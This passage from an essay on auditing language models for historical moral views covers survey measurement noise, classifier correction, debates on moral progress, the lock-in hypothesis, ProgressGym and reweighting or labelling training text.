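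Steps can also interact. Suppose 71% of a model's answers support paid work for wives. Removing the toxicity filter lowers this to 69%, and adding scanned newspapers while keeping the filter lowers it to 62%. If the effects added up, making both changes would give 60%. The result might instead be 55%, because the filter had been discarding part of the newspaper text. Testing one change at a time would miss this, so the researcher needs a fourth model with both changes.

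Training a full-size model for every combination would be very expensive, so most tests would use small models. A clear difference between small models would be good evidence that a filter matters at that size. Finding no difference would prove less, since small models can fail to learn rare material that larger ones pick up.

Tracing answers to training documents takes less compute than an experiment that removes a collection from the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to find training documents that shared text with the moral reasoning of a post-trained Olmo model. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. But pretraining supplies almost all of a model's training text, so most matches would come from there even if post-training had determined the model's moral judgment. Tracing can suggest which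 collection to remove, but it does not replace the experiment.

### When the wording changes the answer

Critics have good evidence that survey questions measure models unreliably. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models, many of them base models, 25 multiple-choice questions from an American census survey. The models tended to pick the option labelled "A", whatever it stood for. Once the researchers averaged over every order of the options, the answers came close to an even split. On average, they were no closer to the American population's answers than to a uniform distribution.

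This can produce a false match. A model that answers almost at random will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, a pattern Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found in opinion surveys. In the example of working wives, leaving out "neither", a coin toss would be 0.08 from the 1969 poll, 0.30 from 1936 and 0.32 from 1998, so random answers would seem to represent Americans of 1969. An audit should therefore report how closely a coin toss matches the reference opinion on every question, and include debates on which that opinion was lopsided.

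The questions may explain part of their result. The census survey asks about things like the respondent's sex and health insurance, and a base model has no reason to prefer either answer when the prompt doesn't describe the respondent. Prompting with unfinished sentences also avoids lettered options, although a model may still prefer a verdict simply because its wording is common.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether such noise is larger than the differences researchers try to measure. They put ten questions to twelve chat models in 30 wordings, repeated one wording ten times, and calculated

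noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The terms of the ratio are the standard deviations of the answers across repeated runs, across wordings and between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that the researchers could score. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, about the distance between some countries. The models' general direction was much more reliable than their exact positions, since all ten models that the researchers could place on the map fell in the half associated with self-expression, as earlier studies had found.

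Their ratio treats the spread between models as the signal, so steady answers can still fail the test if all the models agree. A historical audit could use the gap between eras instead. In the invented example, the standard deviation between wordings is 20 points. The 1936 and 1969 polls are 38 points apart without "neither", but the 1969 and 1998 polls are only 24 apart. The finding that the model is far from 1936 therefore holds up against the objection, but a claim that it "has the values of 1998" does not. Differences between matched models are also fairly safe when both receive the same prompts, because any bias they share will largely cancel out.

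### When a model has no view

A base model predicts text, so it may be a mistake to say it has an opinion on working wives. Libovický's results support this objection, although they come from post-trained models. People's answers to different questions tend to correlate. For instance, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home.

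Libovický compared these correlations between countries and found distances of 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral model that closely matched average American answers was 1.62 away from the American pattern of correlations, so its repeated answers did not behave like a sample of Americans. By the same reasoning, 500 completions from a base model can't be treated as answers from 500 respondents.

Neither of the audit's measures requires the model to hold a view. If a base model continues a sentence with approval in 71% of samples, that is a fact about its output, and it will affect anyone who builds on the model. The objection does rule out saying that the model believes in wives' paid work, or that 71% of the writers in its corpus did. It also counts against using questionnaires with base models. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that base models do poorly on rating scales, and examines their internal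 activity instead.

### Classifiers with present-day assumptions

A language model that sorts the completions may misread old prose. A letter-writer of 1909 might call a wife's job "a great credit to her industry and a sad reflection upon her husband", and a classifier could notice only the praise. Human labels make it possible to correct for such errors:

true share = (labelled share − false rate) / (detection rate − false rate)

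The detection rate is the proportion of approving completions that the classifier labels as approving, and the false rate is the proportion of other completions that it labels as approving. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of completions as approving on both modern and period prose, with a detection rate of 95% on each. If the false rate is 5% on modern prose and 20% on period prose, the corrected shares are 61% and 53%. A single correction for all prompts would hide this difference, so people need to check a separate sample for each era cue and language.

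Automatic quality checks could bias the results before anyone classifies them. *Value Entanglement* found that some models mix up moral and grammatical goodness. In one test, an internal measure meant to track grammar correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings of the sentences and at 0.14 with their grammar ratings. If a researcher used such a model to discard badly written completions, it might discard the offensive ones. Someone should also read a sample of the rejected completions.

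Large differences between eras should survive these corrections, but small ones may not. The recoverability measure avoids having to classify completions, but someone still has to decide which old passages argue for a side. A present-day reader might overlook a defence of the husband's authority that appears as advice on housekeeping. Historians of the period should therefore help choose the passages, and the researcher should publish the selection so that others can dispute it.

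## Whether the skew should be corrected

An audit might show that a base model almost never generates text defending a view that most people once held. Whether its developers should correct this depends partly on why the training text contains so little support for the view. People may have abandoned it after hearing better arguments, or the people who held it may have had no access to a printing press.

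### The case from moral progress

Some moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, see many defeated moral views as similar to the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth. Nobody complains that modern corpora contain few defences of that idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Peter Singer argues that reasoning moved people from loyalty to their own group towards equal concern for everyone, and he credits reasoning with much of the move away from feudalism and racism.

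Torture, slavery, colonial rule and capital punishment have all declined in the past few centuries. Michael Huemer argues that only moral truth explains why these changes were so recent and so consistent in direction. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) describes the mechanism Huemer proposes, in which cognitive ability makes people both less biased and more prestigious, so the least biased people tend to influence everyone else. If Huemer is right, recent proslavery writing is scarce partly because people learned that slavery is wrong, and adding more of it to training text would be like adding obsolete astronomy.

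The essay *Whither Moral Progress?* discusses the objection that anyone who measures the past by its distance from present views will see progress even if opinion changed at random. Suppose that every decade a society picks a tenth of its moral questions at random and decides each again by coin toss. Although nobody learns anything, average agreement with today's views rises from 56% of questions 200 years ago to 67% a century ago, 80% fifty years ago and 95% ten years ago.

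Chance would not make torture, slavery and colonial rule all decline together, so this objection does not defeat Huemer's argument. Rival explanations are a bigger problem for it, because they account for the same pattern without requiring liberal morality to be true. As Sauer and colleagues report, Jeroen Hopster and Nathan Cofnas argue that liberal morality spread because it offers people safety and because liberal societies tend to be richer and better at cooperating.

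Good arguments have also existed for a long time without winning. Anthony Appiah argues that many people thought the slave trade and Chinese footbinding were wrong long before they ended, and that shame and honour made the difference. According to the essay *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, fear of slaveholders' political power persuaded more people in the American North than the suffering of slaves did. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, points out that a lasting movement against slavery arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and concludes that abolition was not inevitable. This doesn't count against the abolitionists' conclusion, since people can discover a truth only once, but it suggests that their arguments needed unusual circumstances to succeed.

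### The case from power

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that power can make people morally blind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her view, people who answer to nobody develop biases that protect their position, and correcting those biases rarely takes just a better argument. It usually takes protest or even violent resistance. Amy Allen, a critical theorist, goes further and argues that reason is always entangled with power. If so, modern readers judge old views by standards that also come partly from the winners, and we can't use a corpus full of the winners' writing to establish that the right side won.

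The history of print supports part of this. Enslaved people published far less than proslavery clergymen because they had so little access to writing, not because their arguments were worse. Fear of ridicule kept other arguments out of print. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, Jeremy Bentham argued publicly for giving all men the vote. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* quotes Singer's account that Bentham told colleagues he would have included women, but expected ridicule that would keep men from getting the vote too. A corpus of Bentham's public arguments from that campaign would contain only his case for male suffrage, but that wouldn't show that the case for women had lost the debate, since Bentham never made it.

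But the fact that power explains why people wrote and kept a text doesn't show that the text is wrong. The argument from power is also a poor guide to what to restore. Slaveholders had presses, pulpits and mobs and still lost, so a developer who boosted every defeated view would boost theirs too. To boost only the views of people who were unjustly silenced, the developer would need a moral standard for injustice, and the argument was supposed to make such standards suspect.

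### How a view lost

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know that the rejection of slavery was moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. Anderson's answer is to judge the process by which opinion changed. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) proposes checking whether the change reduced bias and whether people tested their principles by living under them. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) adds that such tests are more likely to correct biases when everyone affected can take part. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labour after slavery, and freed people's disputes over the terms helped shape what others understood by freedom.

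By this standard, a view's loss is stronger evidence against it in some debates than in others. The defence of slavery lost after formerly enslaved people had joined the argument and several societies had tried abolition, so its decline in later text is reasonable evidence of learning. Freed people's claim to back wages failed in a Congress where they had little or no say, so its failure is much weaker evidence that the claim was wrong. If an emperor burned a heretic's books, the lack of surviving text is no evidence that the heretic was wrong.

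Applying the standard requires testimony from the people affected, which a corpus often lacks. Historians can recover some of that testimony from petitions and court records, but counting the documents for and against a view does not supply it.

### Knowing an argument without adopting it

On a third view, a model should be able to state losing arguments as well as their holders did, whatever answer it gives by default. A developer would raise recoverability and treat the default as a separate decision, and so may not have to decide who deserved to win. One reason to do this comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that people who know only their own side of a case do not understand even that side well.

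People who believe in moral progress have a further reason to agree. If earlier generations were confident and badly wrong, the present one might be too. Sauer and colleagues describe this as an argument for scepticism, but it is also a modest argument for keeping rejected views available in case one of them is right.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn an argument without adopting it. When Dierking and colleagues restored models' ability to recognise and choose an opposing action, the models' defaults mostly stayed the same. Learning the argument still carries a risk, because a model that can write a persuasive defence of racial hierarchy can write one for a propagandist. Users may also mistake a recovered view for a fair picture of the past, which is partly why Talkie's critics wanted a warning beside its answers. Toxicity filtering reduces the propaganda risk, but it also leaves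 the model knowing less about the material it removes.

This view is the most practical of the three because it doesn't require a single verdict on history. It also avoids correcting defaults to match past populations, which can have absurd results. A model corrected to match the 1936 poll would usually disapprove of wives taking paid work. A historian might want that model, but few people would want it as an office assistant. Someone still has to choose the assistant's default, though, and separating that default from the model's knowledge doesn't determine what it should be.

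### The lock-in hypothesis

The choice of default matters more if people absorb a model's answers and repeat them in text that later models train on. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench current beliefs until the alternatives become marginal or disappear.

They first show how this could happen in a mathematical model. A group of people and one AI adviser are trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the adviser their current belief. The adviser combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. In the next round, the adviser learns from the inflated confidence. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

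(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the adviser. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, values just above 0.1 are enough. Larger groups do not automatically pass the threshold, because trust in each member may fall as a group grows. The model also assumes that there is a correct answer, which moral realists accept for moral questions and many others do not.

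Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted another copy that summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, opinions gathered near one extreme. Because every participant was the same model, that model's tendencies may explain some of the clustering.

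The evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. The researchers measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in people's messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to an updated version of a model. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found declines on all six measures, only two of which were statistically significant.

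Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The measures also track which concepts people mention, so they cannot show that people came to agree. The results are too weak to establish that lock-in is happening, but they strengthen the case for preserving losing arguments in a form that models can learn, since lost text cannot be added back later.

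### Learning from nine centuries of change

Qiu had already led an attempt to teach AI systems to follow moral change. For *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues trained 18 models on 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, with two sizes for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They started from Meta's Llama 3, trained it further on each century's text, and then used about 3,000 examples to teach it to answer questions. The examples were chosen to be neutral in values and free of references to any period. The team then used a questionnaire of 5,104 items to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers.

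The century models stand in for people in three tasks:

- **Follow:** an AI system sees each century's preferences in turn and has to match them.
- **Predict:** the system sees the same preferences, but scores points for resembling later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** the system also influences the simulated people, who are then compared with the later century models.

The simplest method retrained the system on each new century's preferences. Two others extended past trends into the future, one in a straight line and one along a curve. For example, if an answer went from −1 (rejected) in one century's model to +1 (accepted) in the next, the straight line would predict a strength of +3 for the century after. The table shows each method's best score with the smaller models.

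| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain each century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 38.6 |
| Straight-line forecast | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curved forecast | 6.75 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

The forecasting methods did slightly worse than simple retraining at the task designed for forecasting. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as "merely exploratory". The scores are hard to interpret because the century models closely resembled each other on some groups of questions, so a system could score well without learning much about change. The resemblance might mean that basic morality has been stable, but the researchers acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical values. When they asked the large thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it began a sentence with "In many monarchies", as a modern encyclopedia might.

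The text is a poor sample of nine centuries of moral opinion. It is almost entirely in English, and about 69% of it comes from a single collection of legal and administrative documents, judging by the published document counts and average lengths. The mix of sources also changes over time, so an apparent change in values may only reflect a shift from sermons to court judgments. Before training, a small modern language model rewrote passages to correct scanning errors and put old or foreign wording into modern English, and it may have modernised some of the moral vocabulary too.

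Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but Predict and Coevolve count resemblance to later centuries as progress. If a society's values got worse, a system that predicted the decline would score well. *ProgressGym* can therefore test whether a system predicts changes in the benchmark's corpus, but it can't show that the changes were improvements.

### Labels for date and politics

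If the aim is to make old views recoverable, an easy remedy is to label each training passage with where it comes from. Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, trained small models on nineteenth-century newspapers with the year or the paper's politics written before each passage. The models learned to use the labels. Given a sentence about the British monarch with the pronoun missing, a model filled in "her" when the label was 1860 and "his" when it was 1810.

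When the year was hidden, the best model's guess was off by about 6 years on average, compared with 14 for always guessing the most common year. Passages from radical papers were harder to predict than others, and date labels reduced this gap by about 7.5%. Gains on other tasks were small and inconsistent. These models were tiny by current standards, but under the mixture formula a reliable label should have a similar effect in a large model, by making it clearer which era's answers fit a prompt. Labels for authors would be harder to supply, because many pamphlets are anonymous and the words of a court deposition come from both a witness and a clerk.

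### What reweighting can and cannot do

Developers can also make scarce text count for more by repeating it. This may help a model learn material that it would otherwise ignore, but it adds no new information. Statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size:

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each text. Suppose a corpus has 95 texts for view A and 5 for view B. Giving A's texts a weight of 1 and B's a weight of 19 gives each view half the total. The weights add up to 190 and their squares to 1,900, so n is 190² / 1,900 = 19. For estimating an average, the 100 weighted texts are only as informative as 19 equally weighted ones, assuming that the texts are independent and equally variable. Each of B's five authors now has a tenth of the total weight, including any crank among them.

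When two groups of *a* and *b* texts each get half the weight, the formula simplifies to 4ab / (a + b). If B has five texts, the result stays below 20 no matter how many texts A has. If A has 95, five more texts for B would raise the result from 19 to 36.

Beelen and van Strien's newspapers present almost the same problem. Their collection has 1,156 million tokens from one liberal London paper, *The Sun*, and 61 million from its only radical paper, *The Statesman*. Giving the two papers equal weight would mean counting each radical token about 19 times. A model could then learn *The Statesman*'s opinions thoroughly, and perhaps memorise some of its articles, without learning how other radicals disagreed with it.

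Choosing the weights is also difficult. As Qiu and colleagues note, getting an unbiased estimate from a biased sample requires a model of how the sampling worked. For old moral views, that means knowing the factors in the selection chain, and historians rarely know them all.

### Adding text

Digitising neglected collections is usually more useful than reweighting the existing ones. Researchers can use publishers' directories to find which newspapers are missing. Manuscript letters would add views that people such as Bentham kept out of print. This work is slow and expensive, and it can recover only what survived.

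Translation can do the same for languages that a corpus barely covers, provided the original text is included too. An automatic translator trained mostly on modern text may replace an unfamiliar moral idea with a familiar one, and a reader without the original couldn't tell.

Talat and Lauscher (2022), in *Back to the Future*, propose a more radical remedy: writing training text for a history that did not happen. They replaced "he" and "she" with "xe", a gender-neutral pronoun, throughout a set of Wikipedia articles and trained an existing model on the result. Its internal representation of "xe" moved closer to that of "person". They warn that someone could use the same method to erase a group from the record. For moral history, another danger is that arguments invented for people who left none would teach a model what a present-day author imagines they thought. Such text might be useful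 if labeled as fiction, but it would not be evidence about the past.

Reweighting training text cannot restore a view that left no text, and where only a little survives, it may come from an unusual person. If a developer repeated Toussaint Louverture's 1793 proclamation a thousand times in the training data, the model would learn more about what one general wrote, but nothing more about what the half a million enslaved people of Saint-Domingue believed.
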